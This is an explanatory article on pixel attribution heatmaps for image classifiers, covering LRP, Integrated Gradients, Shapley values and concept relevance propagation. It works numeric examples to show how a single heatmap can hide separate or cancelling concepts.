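# Why a single pixel heatmap cannot separate the concepts behind an image classification, and what structured explanations add

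## What a heatmap measures

A heatmap is an image that gives each pixel of a photograph, or each small patch of pixels, one score for its contribution to an image classifier's output. For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a butterfly on a leaf "monarch". In the heatmap for that label, the wings and body are red, which marks pixels that raised the score for "monarch". Blue marks pixels that lowered it, and pixels that made little difference are pale. The heatmap shows that the classifier found its evidence on the insect and not on the leaf. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, examined monarchs and five other kinds of butterfly with such heatmaps, and the patterns that counted towards "monarch" lay on the wings and body.

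Attribution methods divide a model's output among its inputs or its internal units. The share that a pixel receives is called its relevance. Positive relevance is evidence that the object being classified is present, and negative relevance is evidence against it (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*).

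### From pixels to logits

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A neural network passes these numbers through a sequence of layers, each made of many small units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero. The result, called the unit's activation, becomes an input to the next layer. VGG16, a 2014 network used in much of the foundational research on heatmaps, has 138 million weights. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, reports that VGG16 needs 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one image of 224 by 224 pixels. With so many weights and operations, nobody can find the reason for a classification by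 reading the weights.

In convolutional networks such as VGG16, most layers keep the layout of the image. Such a layer applies each of its small sets of weights at every position, and the grid of responses to one set is called a channel. A channel records where and how strongly some pattern occurs. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) links channel 274 in a late layer of a VGG16 to fur. A layer has hundreds of channels, and the list of their values at one position is the activation vector at that position. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) describes a modified version of the network GoogLeNet whose last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 positions and 1,024 channels, which makes 196 activation vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

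The final layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods for classifiers with many classes usually explain the logit, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the problem that way. The choice matters because the probability of "monarch" can rise when only the logit for "admiral" has fallen.

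### Four ways to score pixels

Class activation maps need the least arithmetic. They apply to networks that, after the last convolutional layer, sum or average each channel over all positions, multiply each result by a weight for the class, and add up the products. All of these steps are sums, so their order does not matter. One can equally well start at a single position p, multiply each channel's activation a_i(p) by the class weight w_i, and add:

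M(p) = Σ_i w_i a_i(p)

The values M(p) form the map, and together they make up the logit exactly, apart from the bias. Zhou and colleagues enlarged this coarse grid to the size of the photograph. AlexNet and VGGnet do not end in the way the method requires. Their final layers mix all positions together, so the researchers had to remove them. GoogLeNet already ended suitably, but they removed some of its layers too, because a finer grid than its 7 by 7 positions located objects better. After retraining, the altered networks in most cases lost 1 to 2 per cent in classification performance.

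Integrated Gradients starts from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. The gradient at the photograph itself can mislead. Suppose an output climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input has made all the difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore follow a straight line from a neutral baseline image x′, usually a black one, to the photograph x. They average the gradient along the way and multiply it by the pixel's total change:

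R_p = (x_p − x′_p) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_p dα

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still starts from this formula and gives the black image as an example of a baseline. With that baseline, a perfectly black pixel on a monarch's wing gets a score of zero whatever the network does with it, because x_p and x′_p are equal.

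Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a reward among players who earned it together. Here the players are pixels or patches. The procedure removes all patches from the image, for instance by setting them to zero, then puts them back one at a time and measures how much the output changes each time. The change a patch makes depends on which patches are already back, so its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that no other additive attribution satisfies all three of these conditions: the scores sum to the output, an absent feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Even an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! orders, too many to compute, so programs sample a few at random, often with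 patches as players. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels reduce an image of 224 by 224 from 50,176 players to 196. Images with half their patches missing are also unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that this produces artefacts.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method of Bach and colleagues, treats the output unit's logit as its relevance and redistributes all of it backwards, layer by layer, from each unit to its inputs until it reaches the pixels. This takes about as long as one forward and one backward pass through the network, much less than sampling Shapley values. However, LRP needs access to every layer and a suitable rule for each type of layer.

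### The LRP-0 rule and conservation

The basic rule, LRP-0, hands relevance down in proportion to what each input contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_h a_h w_hj) × R_j

Here a_i is the activation of unit i in the lower layer, w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j in the layer above, and R_j is the relevance already assigned to unit j. The fraction is unit i's share of the total input to unit j.

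Suppose the logit for "monarch" depends on two units. One responds to orange and has an activation of 2 and a weight of 3. The other responds to green foliage and has an activation of 1 and a weight of −2. Their contributions are 6 and −2, so the logit is 4. The rule assigns the orange unit a relevance of 6/4 × 4 = 6 and the foliage unit a relevance of −2/4 × 4 = −2. One layer down, suppose two pixels supply 1.5 and 0.5 of the orange unit's activation. They receive three quarters and one quarter of its relevance, which is 4.5 and 1.5. If the foliage unit has only one input pixel, that pixel receives the full −2. The three pixel scores add up to the logit, 4.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 4.

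This property is called conservation, and it means that all relevance scores add up to the output being explained. It is also called completeness, efficiency or local accuracy. With Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline, which is nearly the output for the photograph itself when the baseline's output is close to zero. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) points out that in LRP the sum is exact only without biases. If the output unit in the example had a bias of 1, the logit would be 5, the two inputs would still receive 6 and −2, and the remaining 1 would be assigned to the bias.

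LRP-0 also breaks down when the contributions to a unit cancel and the denominator becomes zero. A common remedy, LRP-ε, adds a small number ε to the denominator but loses some relevance. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* set ε to 1 in the classification layer of its tissue classifiers. With that value, the two units above would receive 4.8 and −1.6, and a fifth of the logit would be lost. More recently, *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) starts from the same basic rule, and *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) sends relevance through the computation graph, the record of operations that software such as PyTorch keeps to calculate gradients.

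Conservation is a useful check on a heatmap's total, but a heatmap can pass it and still be wrong. Bach and colleagues gave a counterexample that divides the output among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. For the two units above, this gives scores of 3 and 1. They add up to 4, as conservation requires, but the foliage now wrongly appears as evidence for a monarch.

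Even sound methods can divide the same output differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where both inputs have a baseline of 0 and their actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values credit half to each input, because the output stays at 0 unless both change. The researchers called the preference for one answer "somewhat subjective". Such differences are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A heatmap is therefore hard to judge unless its maker states the method, the baseline and the propagation rule.

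### Locating the evidence

Heatmaps are good at finding the part of the image that mattered. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a benchmark in which a program must name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. Their networks had learned from class labels alone, so the researchers derived the boxes from the heatmaps. They typically kept the region where the map exceeded 20 per cent of its maximum and drew a box around its largest connected part. A network failed on an image if none of its five guesses had both the right class and the right place. With some extra rules for choosing among boxes, the failure rate was 37.1 per cent. That is close to the 34.2 per cent for AlexNet, which had learned from boxes, but well above the 26.7 per cent for a box-trained GoogLeNet. The maps also differ by class. In one photograph, the map for "dome" marks the round upper part of a building and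 the map for "palace" marks the flat lower part.

Bounding boxes are an imperfect test of a heatmap, because a network may use what surrounds the object. Sundararajan and colleagues show a cabbage butterfly whose heatmap also marks pixels on the leaf. A box test would count those pixels as errors, although the network may have relied on them. Sometimes evidence outside the object is the main thing a user needs to know about. Samek and colleagues describe a competition-winning model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the photographs. Because the tag and the horse are in different parts of the image, a map of where the evidence lies is enough to reveal the problem.

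### Concepts and structured explanations

Location is less informative when several kinds of evidence occupy the same place, as they do on a butterfly's wing. Each kind can be described as a concept, which is a visual pattern that the model represents as a unit, direction or subspace of a layer's activations. A direction is a fixed mixture of channels, and a subspace is a set of directions treated together as one concept. Mixtures are useful because a single unit often has no role that a person can identify. People label a concept by looking at the images in which it counts most, and Achtibat and colleagues call their own labels subjective.

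Chormai and colleagues extracted eight subspaces from NFNet-F0, a 2021 network, using photographs of the six butterfly classes. One subspace responds to the orange and black texture of the monarch's wings. It is a class-specific concept because it contributes to only one of the classes compared, "monarch". Another subspace responds to white dots. It is a shared concept because it contributes to several of the classes compared, including "monarch" and "admiral", a butterfly with white dots on its wings. Whether a concept is class-specific or shared depends on which classes are compared. Adding the viceroy, whose wings are nearly the same as the monarch's, might well make the orange and black texture a shared concept.

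A structured explanation scores combinations of pixels and concepts, or relations between parts, instead of giving each pixel a single score. For the monarch, a joint explanation would give a pixel near the edge of the wing one score for its contribution through the white dots and another for its contribution through the orange and black texture. An ordinary heatmap adds the two together. A relational explanation might instead score pairs of patches, so a patch of white dots and a patch of orange wing could receive a high score together even if neither contributed much alone.

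## How one heatmap hides several concepts

A patch near the edge of a monarch's wing can raise the logit for "monarch" through its white dots and its orange and black bands at once. Let R_p be the relevance of patch p in an ordinary heatmap, and R_pk the part of it that comes through concept k. The heatmap score is the sum of these joint scores over all concepts:

R_p = Σ_k R_pk

An ordinary heatmap displays only R_p. If a patch scores 4, the viewer cannot tell whether the joint scores behind it are 3 and 1, 1 and 3, or 7 and −3. Chormai and colleagues, who set out the identity in this form, describe the heatmap as a coarse-graining of the joint scores, meaning a summary that keeps only their totals.

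### Where the identity comes from

Joint scores refer to one chosen layer of the network. Everything the pixels contribute to the logit passes through that layer, so the concepts account for all of it only if they cover the whole layer. An explanation that separates out only the white dots and the orange bands therefore needs a remainder for whatever passes through the rest of the layer.

The derivation is shortest for Gradient × Input, an attribution method that multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient at that pixel. Let x_p be the pixel's value, h_k the activation that represents concept k, and y the logit. The chain rule splits the gradient into one term per concept:

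x_p × ∂y/∂x_p = Σ_k (x_p × ∂y/∂h_k × ∂h_k/∂x_p)

The left side is R_p, and each term on the right is one R_pk. The identity also holds for LRP, because one can follow only the relevance that flows back through a single concept.

Applying Integrated Gradients or Shapley values twice, from the logit to the concepts and then from each concept to the pixels, takes so much computation that Chormai and colleagues replaced part of it with an approximation. The joint scores still add up to the logit if the baseline produces zero, but a single pixel's joint scores usually do not add up to its score in the ordinary heatmap.

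The mismatch comes from the approximation, not from Integrated Gradients itself. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) score each path that leads from a pixel, through one unit per layer, to the output. The scores of all paths that start at a pixel add up exactly to its Integrated Gradients score. Grouping the paths by the unit they cross in a chosen layer therefore gives joint scores that satisfy the identity.

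### Two models with the same heatmap

Suppose two classifiers both give a photograph a "monarch" logit of 6, and all the evidence comes from two patches of the wing. The networks use the same two concepts, but in different proportions:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Total from white dots | Total from orange bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 from dots + 1 from bands = 4 | 1 from dots + 1 from bands = 2 | 4 | 2 |
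| Model B | 1 from dots + 3 from bands = 4 | 1 from dots + 1 from bands = 2 | 2 | 4 |

Both heatmaps show 4 and 2, but the dots supply 4 of the 6 points in model A and only 2 in model B. If the contributions simply add up, a monarch with no visible dots would get a logit of 2 from model A and 4 from model B. Someone comparing the models by their heatmaps would expect both to handle such a butterfly equally well.

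The heatmap contains too few numbers to recover the joint scores. An image with 196 patches and eight concepts has 1,568 joint scores, but the heatmap gives only 196 sums. Knowing each concept's total as well is still not enough to determine the joint scores. In model A, bands contribute 1 point on patch 1, but the same heatmap and concept totals of 4 and 2 would also fit a network in which patch 1 gets all 4 of its points from dots and patch 2 gets both of its points from bands.

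### Scores that cancel

The heatmap loses even more information when some joint scores are negative, because they can cancel positive ones. If a patch receives +3 through one concept and −3 through another, its heatmap score is 0. It then looks the same as a patch with no evidence, although it contains strong evidence for and against the class. In a network where contributions add up, covering the whole patch would not reveal the cancellation, since the logit would stay the same, but removing only the negative concept would raise the logit by 3.

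Classifiers use concepts as evidence against a class. *CE-FAM* (2025) estimates how much named concepts contribute to the output of a ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network. For the class "indigo bunting", a blue bird, the concept "yellow" has a large negative contribution. This makes sense because yellow is typical of the goldfinch, another class the network has to tell apart from the bunting, but there is no independent record of the true contributions to check the estimate against. A patch where blue feathers meet a yellow leaf might contain strong evidence both for and against "indigo bunting" and still look pale on the heatmap.

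Opposing evidence also occurs at single positions inside networks. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, studied a unit in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to curves. They split the unit's input from the layer below into positive and negative contributions. In some images the two came from different places, which a red and blue map can show. In others they came from different channels at the same place, which the researchers coloured green. A map that adds up the channels first loses this distinction.

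Hamblin and colleagues also warn against reading too much into such pairs. Two scores that cancel do not always correspond to two patterns that a person could recognise, because a network may represent more features than a layer has units. The features then overlap, and a unit can receive large positive and negative contributions from an image that contains nothing relevant to it.

An input can score zero even when removing it would change the output. Liu and colleagues use the function d = a + b − a × b, which outputs 3 for a = −1 and b = 2. The input a affects the output directly through the first term and indirectly through the product. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns −1 to the direct route and +1 to the indirect one, so a scores 0. But setting a to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 2.

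The same researchers found cancellation in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They examined a hidden unit that was highly active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the logit for 3. The unit affects each logit through 16,384 paths. Its positive and negative paths to the logit for 3 cancelled, even though they were about as strong as those to the logits for 8 and 9, on which the unit had a large net effect. The researchers chose this unit partly because its activity correlated only weakly with its contribution, so this case can't be used to estimate how common such cancellation is.

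*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) measured the contributions of channels in a ResNet-50 across the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the early layers, channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones too, but this correlation weakened in later layers. The opposing contributions came from different positions within one channel, so they cancel when someone adds up the positions to rank the channels. A ranking of concepts can therefore hide opposing evidence, just as a heatmap can.

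Designers of attribution methods have long known about cancellation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced a rule named RevealCancel, which assesses a unit's positive inputs without the negative ones, and vice versa. This reduces the distortion inside each unit, but the method still sums contributions into one score per pixel, so contributions through different concepts can cancel there.

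### The same region for different reasons

Concepts can also be hard to tell apart when nothing cancels. Achtibat and colleagues show three portraits that a network assigned to the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and 60+. All three heatmaps highlight the eyes, but when the researchers separated the concepts, they found a different reason for each prediction. The network responded to large irises and round eyes in the child, and to the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows in the young adult. In the oldest person, it responded to heavy wrinkles around the eyes and on the eyelids, pronounced tear sacs and a large nose.

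These reasons lead us to expect different errors. Retouching the wrinkles could well change the prediction for the oldest person, but we have no reason to expect that smoother skin would make the network predict a higher age for the child. The three heatmaps don't show this difference.

The other case is a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The heatmap marks the head most strongly, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It does not show whether the network used the colour of these parts, their shape or both. It also does not show how much these parts mattered compared with the feathers.

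Separating the concepts showed that the head mattered mainly because of two of them, which the researchers labelled "red spot" and "black eyes". But the dotted texture, which covers much of the bird's body, was the most relevant feature for the prediction. A concept whose relevance is spread over many pixels can have more total relevance than one concentrated in a few, so the brightest region of a heatmap need not contain the most important concept.

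The separated explanation also suggests that colour mattered. The "red spot" concept was also active on a red stripe in the tail feathers, and its example images were all red. Still, the researchers selected both cases as illustrations. It would take an experiment to show whether the network would still recognise the flicker if the stripe were another colour.

### Testing for entanglement by editing the image

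A tester can run such an experiment without separating the concepts. The tester changes one property of the image, holds the others as fixed as possible, and compares the change in the logit with what the viewer expected from the heatmap. For the flicker, a viewer who believes the network recognises the shape of the head should expect little change when the red stripe turns grey at the same brightness. It is best to write this expectation down before the edit, because many results seem obvious afterwards.

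Colour, texture and shape each need a different kind of edit. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed colour by converting images to grey or by shuffling the colour channels. They suppressed texture with smoothing filters. To suppress shape, they cut the image into a grid of patches and shuffled or rotated them. On 800 photographs they also measured how much texture and how much shape several edits left intact:

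| Edit | Texture kept | Shape kept |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 52% | 80% |
| Gaussian blur | 35% | 66% |
| Box blur | 19% | 36% |
| Patch shuffle, 6 × 6 grid | 100% | 18% |

The bilateral filter smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, which makes it the best choice here for testing texture. Box blur removes more texture, but it also destroys almost two thirds of the shape. If the logit falls after a box blur, the tester cannot tell whether the loss of texture or the loss of shape caused it.

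An edit that changes several properties at once can mislead researchers about which one affected the classification. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, for instance a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks tended to classify these images by texture, and many researchers concluded that such networks are biased towards texture. Burgert and colleagues object that the added "texture" also contained colours and pieces of outline, and that it covered the background as well as the object.

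When one property was suppressed at a time, an ordinary ResNet50 kept 92 per cent of its original accuracy without colour and 80 per cent with texture smoothed by a bilateral filter. It kept only 28 per cent after a 6 × 6 patch shuffle, which breaks up local shapes. A ResNet50 trained with a modern procedure kept 62 per cent after the same shuffle, so the architecture alone does not determine how much the model depends on local shape. The comparison between texture and shape is slightly uneven, because the filter leaves about half the texture in place while the shuffle removes most of the shape. However, other edits that suppress the same properties gave similar patterns.

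Which edit to try first depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape, networks for medical images more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images more on texture. These are averages over datasets, so a single prediction may depend on something else.

Changing the background calls for a control edit, because any inserted patch disturbs the image. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, inserted a patch of grass into images and, as a control, a black patch in its place. The table gives the model's confidence in two similar breeds of sled dog:

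| | Siberian husky | Alaskan malamute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| Black patch | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| Grass patch | 0.117 | 0.100 |

The black patch lowered both values slightly. Grass lowered the husky value further and raised the malamute value, so the model used grass as evidence for the malamute over the husky. The differences are only a few hundredths. The test also doesn't show whether the colour or the texture of the grass was responsible. Testing a plain green patch could help to settle this.

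### Reading the result of an edit

If the logit falls clearly after the edit but not after the control, the network relied on the edited property in this image. If the heatmap gave the viewer no reason to expect that fall, it hid something that matters. The size of the fall generally differs from the joint score R_pk, because an edit measures how the output changes when one piece of evidence is removed and the rest remains, whereas relevance divides up the output for the unedited image. The two match when contributions simply add up, as in models A and B.

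A fall in the logit also does not show what caused it. *What is Missing?* (2026) points out that swapping content in an image also deletes content. It is then hard to tell whether the prediction relied on the presence of one concept, the absence of a competing one, or both. Turning the flicker's stripe grey removes red and adds grey, and the added grey might itself lower the logit. If the logit falls by a similar amount when the edit is repeated with several colours, the loss of red is the more likely cause.

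An unchanged logit has more possible explanations. The network may not use the property. The edit may have been too weak, since smoothing leaves some texture and shuffling leaves some shape. A stronger edit can address this, but it usually damages other properties too. Another part of the image may be enough to maintain the logit on its own. The edit may also have removed equal amounts of evidence for and against the class.

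If an edit to the image raises the class logit, it either removed evidence against the class or added evidence for it. Suppose a photo shows an indigo bunting among yellow flowers, and turning the flowers grey raises the bunting logit. If the heatmap was pale at the flowers, the rise suggests that positive and negative scores had cancelled there. It could also mean that the heatmap was wrong, or that the edit left artefacts that the network responded to. A control edit that alters the flowers equally strongly but leaves them yellow would help to rule out artefacts.

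### Sharper and more accurate heatmaps

A sharper heatmap would help separate concepts that lie side by side. On the monarch's wing, patches small enough to contain either a dot or a piece of an orange band would separate much of what larger patches mix together. But a finer grid could not separate the colour of the red stripe from its shape, because each pixel in the stripe would still get only one score. Even neighbouring concepts share pixels. A white dot stands out because of the dark wing around it, so the dark pixels can contribute to both the dot and the bands.

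A sharper map is also not necessarily more accurate. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026) presents a network that identifies tree species from photographs of bark, and compares two heatmap methods on 200 test images. Grad-CAM is a form of class activation map that takes its channel weights from gradients, and Grad-CAM++ is a later variant. Grad-CAM++ produced sharper maps, but Grad-CAM did better on every measure in tests that removed or restored pixels in order of relevance and recorded the effect on the output.

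Greater accuracy would not solve the problem either. The heatmaps of models A and B are exact, yet they are identical. Real heatmaps also contain errors. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested attribution methods on artificial logic problems, for which they could work out which inputs a correct answer requires. Every method missed necessary information in some situations. Better methods might correct some of these failures, but the researchers also stress that a single score per input loses information about how the inputs work together. Accuracy still matters, because joint scores inherit the errors of the attribution method that produced them.

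Viewers also cannot judge how well a heatmap explains a prediction by how clear it looks. In a user study by Achtibat and colleagues, participants judged from an explanation whether a black border around the image had influenced the prediction. They rated the fine-grained maps from Integrated Gradients and LRP as the clearest. Yet the group that saw Integrated Gradients was right only about half the time, no better than guessing, and reported the highest confidence. The group that saw separate concept heatmaps did best, although it rated them the least clear. Those heatmaps came with example images for each concept, so the study does not show how much of the advantage came from the separation alone.

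## Computing a separate heatmap for each concept

To get one heatmap per concept, one applies an attribution method twice. The first application divides the logit among the concepts, which gives each concept its relevance R_k. The second divides each R_k among the pixels, which gives the joint scores R_pk. Chormai and colleagues write the two steps as

R_k = E(y, h)

R_pk = E(R_k, x)

where E(a, b) means "attribute a to b", y is the logit, h stands for the activations of the concepts, and x is the image. In model A, for instance, the first step divides the logit of 6 into 4 for the white dots and 2 for the orange bands. The second step divides the 4 into 3 for patch 1 and 1 for patch 2.

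The procedure assumes that someone has already chosen the concepts. In the simplest case, each channel of a layer counts as one concept. Researchers can also search for directions that mix several channels, but the two steps stay the same.

### At the last layer

For networks that average each channel over all positions before the final layer, both steps are simple arithmetic. A class activation map sums w_i a_i(p) over all channels i. If each channel is a concept, the heatmap for channel i is the single term w_i a_i(p), and the heatmaps for all channels add up to the class activation map.

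*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) extends this to concepts that mix channels. It splits the activation vector at each position into one part per concept and multiplies each part by the class weights. Suppose a layer has three channels with weights 2, −1 and −1 for "monarch". White dots activate only channel 1, so their direction is (1, 0, 0). Orange bands activate channels 1 and 2 equally, so their direction is (1, 1, 0). Neither concept involves channel 3, so it forms a remainder.

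| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | (3, 1, 1) | (4, 3, 1) | |
| White dots | (2, 0, 0), score 4 | (1, 0, 0), score 2 | 3 |
| Orange bands | (1, 1, 0), score 1 | (3, 3, 0), score 3 | 2 |
| Remainder | (0, 0, 1), score −1 | (0, 0, 1), score −1 | −1 |
| Class activation map | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At position 1, channel 2 has an activation of 1. Only the bands can account for it, so their part is (1, 1, 0), and the other 2 units of channel 1 belong to the dots. The class activation map shows 4 at both positions, but most of the evidence at position 1 comes from the dots, while at position 2 most of it comes from the bands. The averages in the last column add up to the logit, apart from any output bias, which belongs to no concept.

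The remainder consists of all directions at right angles to every concept, and it can also affect the logit. Vielhaben and colleagues explained why a ResNet50 had classified a photograph as a police van. They suggested windows, livery, blue lights, a building and tyres as labels for the concepts. Windows and livery contributed most to the "police van" logit, and the remainder, which mainly covered the background, was the only part that lowered it.

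Concept directions do not have to be at right angles, and those in the table are not. When they are not, the score of one concept depends on the other concepts in the set. If the direction of the bands were (0, 1, 0), the dots would receive all of channel 1, and their score at position 1 would be 6 instead of 4. A heatmap for "white dots" is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the other concepts.

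Mapping the length of each part shows how strongly a concept is present at each position. Vielhaben and colleagues call the result a concept activation map and compared it with the positive scores in the concept heatmaps. The mean correlation across the concepts of ten ImageNet classes was 0.45. They take this as a sign that the scores are sensible, but the correlation is too low for a map of where a concept is present to replace a map of where it mattered.

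The last-layer method works for ResNets, Inception networks and some vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. It works for Swin transformers because they average over positions before they classify, but not for transformers that classify from a separate class token. The heatmaps are as coarse as the last layer, and enlarging them to the size of the photograph preserves the sums but adds no detail.

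### Concept relevance propagation

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method of Achtibat and colleagues, can separate the channels of earlier layers too, and its heatmaps have one score per pixel. It is LRP with a filter:

1. Run the image through the network and store all activations.
2. Start with the logit for the chosen class and set the relevance of all other classes to zero.
3. Apply LRP backwards as far as the chosen layer. Every channel now has a relevance score at each position, and their sum over all positions is R_k.
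4. Keep the relevance of one channel at all positions and set the relevance of the other channels to zero.
5. Continue with LRP down to the pixels. The result is the heatmap for that channel.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the next channel.

Step 2 is part of any LRP heatmap for a single class. CRP adds step 4, which applies the same kind of filter inside the network. In the chosen layer, the amount of relevance that unit j passes down to input i is

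R_i←j = (a_i w_ij / Σ_h a_h w_hj) × δ_jk × R_j

where δ_jk is 1 if unit j belongs to channel k and 0 otherwise.

The orange unit and the foliage unit from the LRP-0 example had relevance scores of 6 and −2. Suppose that pixel 1 supplies three quarters of the orange unit's activation. Pixel 2 supplies the other quarter and also everything that the foliage unit receives:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Total |
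|---|---|---|---|
| Through the orange unit | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Through the foliage unit | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Ordinary heatmap | 4.5 | −0.5 | 4 |

The ordinary heatmap shows pixel 2 as weak evidence against "monarch". CRP separates its positive contribution through orange from its negative contribution through foliage.

The filter removes only relevance. Every unit keeps the activation it had when the network classified the image, so the fractions in the formula are the same as in ordinary LRP. Switching off a channel in the network itself, by contrast, changes the activations in all later layers and possibly the logit.

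The filter can also keep several channels at once. Keeping two channels of the same layer gives the sum of their heatmaps, which Achtibat and colleagues compare to a logical OR. Keeping one channel in each of two layers gives only the relevance that passes through both, which they compare to a logical AND. These terms describe only the filter, so an AND heatmap does not prove that the network needs both concepts.

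The same backward flow can show what a concept consists of. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, the researchers examined a VGG16 channel they had labelled "animal on branch" and added up the relevance that flowed from it to each channel in the layers below. Much of it went to channels for horizontal wood, for brown, knobby surfaces and for colourful feathers. Example images alone could have been enough to label the channel, but the breakdown also shows which simpler patterns supported the concept in this photograph.

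The concept heatmaps for an image are best shown on one colour scale, with R_k next to each. If each heatmap has its own scale, a concept that contributed almost nothing can look as red as the most important one. Even on a common scale, colour is an unreliable measure of a concept's total relevance, because relevance can be spread over many pixels, as it was for the Northern Flicker's dotted feathers.

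### Choosing reference images by relevance

Researchers usually label a channel by looking at the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead rank the images in a dataset by the channel's relevance for a chosen class and look at the highest-ranked ones. The ranking can use the channel's total relevance across all positions, which favours images that contain the pattern in many places, or its highest relevance at a single position, which favours images with one strong instance.

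The two rankings can differ because relevance also depends on what the later layers do with the activation. Suppose a channel has an activation of 10 in one image, but each unit of activation adds only 0.1 to the logit for "dog", so its relevance is 1. In another image the activation is only 4, but each unit adds 0.5, so the relevance is 2. The first image ranks higher by activation and the second by relevance. The effect of each unit of activation can vary between images because, for example, a later ReLU outputs zero when its total input is negative, and the channel then contributes nothing through that ReLU.

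In one VGG16 network, the images that most activated a group of channels suggested that the channels respond to white strokes. The images in which the channels were most relevant showed that the network used them mainly to detect strokes in written characters. Ranking images by relevance also gives a separate set for each class. These sets showed that the network used one of the channels to detect whiskers for "puma" and the threads of the web for "spider web".

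Vielhaben and colleagues choose their example images by activation because, they argue, it shows which structures the network has learned, including those that do not contribute to the class in question. Images chosen by relevance are more suitable for explaining one classification, but a label based on them can be too narrow. Someone who had seen only the puma images, for example, might call the channel a whisker detector. Looking at images chosen each way, or at the most relevant images for several classes, reduces this risk.

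It can be hard to see what the examples have in common from whole photographs, so Achtibat and colleagues crop each one to the region that can influence the channel's most active unit. They then compute a CRP heatmap for the channel, smooth it, and black out everything below a threshold, such as 40 per cent of the maximum. In one set, the crops still contained varied objects, but the heatmaps showed that the channel responded to their orange and red parts.

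### The concept atlas

A set of concept heatmaps soon becomes hard to compare by eye. The concept atlas of Achtibat and colleagues combines them into one picture. A program divides the photograph into superpixels, small connected regions of similar pixels. Within each region, it sums each channel's joint scores R_pk and ranks the channels by their totals. The region gets the colour of the highest-ranked channel, and dots in another colour mark the second-ranked one.

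The researchers made such an atlas for a photograph of a green anole, a small lizard, on a stone wall. The most relevant channels corresponded to lizard legs and heads, a dark spot with a bright border, the stone wall, green vegetation, and a grainy texture. The dark spot matched the lizard's eye, and the grainy texture appeared on both the wall and the lizard's scales. An ordinary heatmap could show that the wall and the lizard both mattered, but not that they shared the texture concept.

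The atlas leaves out the size of the scores. A region looks the same whether its main concept has nearly all the relevance or only slightly more than the next one. Concepts with negative scores end up at the bottom of the ranking, so evidence against the class rarely appears. The atlas helps in deciding which concept heatmaps to look at, but it cannot replace them.

### Directions that are not single channels

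If white dots correspond to a mixture of channels, no single channel carries their relevance, and CRP has nothing to filter. Chormai and colleagues solve this by adding a virtual layer after the chosen layer. It multiplies the activation vector a by a matrix Uᵀ, which translates it into concept activations, and then multiplies the result by U, which translates it back:

a → h = Uᵀa → a′ = Uh = a

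The matrix U is orthogonal, meaning its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so multiplying by U reverses the multiplication by Uᵀ. The restored vector a′ therefore equals a, and the network's output stays the same. Between the two multiplications, however, each concept now has its own units. The columns of U form blocks U_1, U_2 and so on, one per concept. A block has one column if its concept is a single direction and several if it is a subspace. The activations of concept k are h_k = U_kᵀa.

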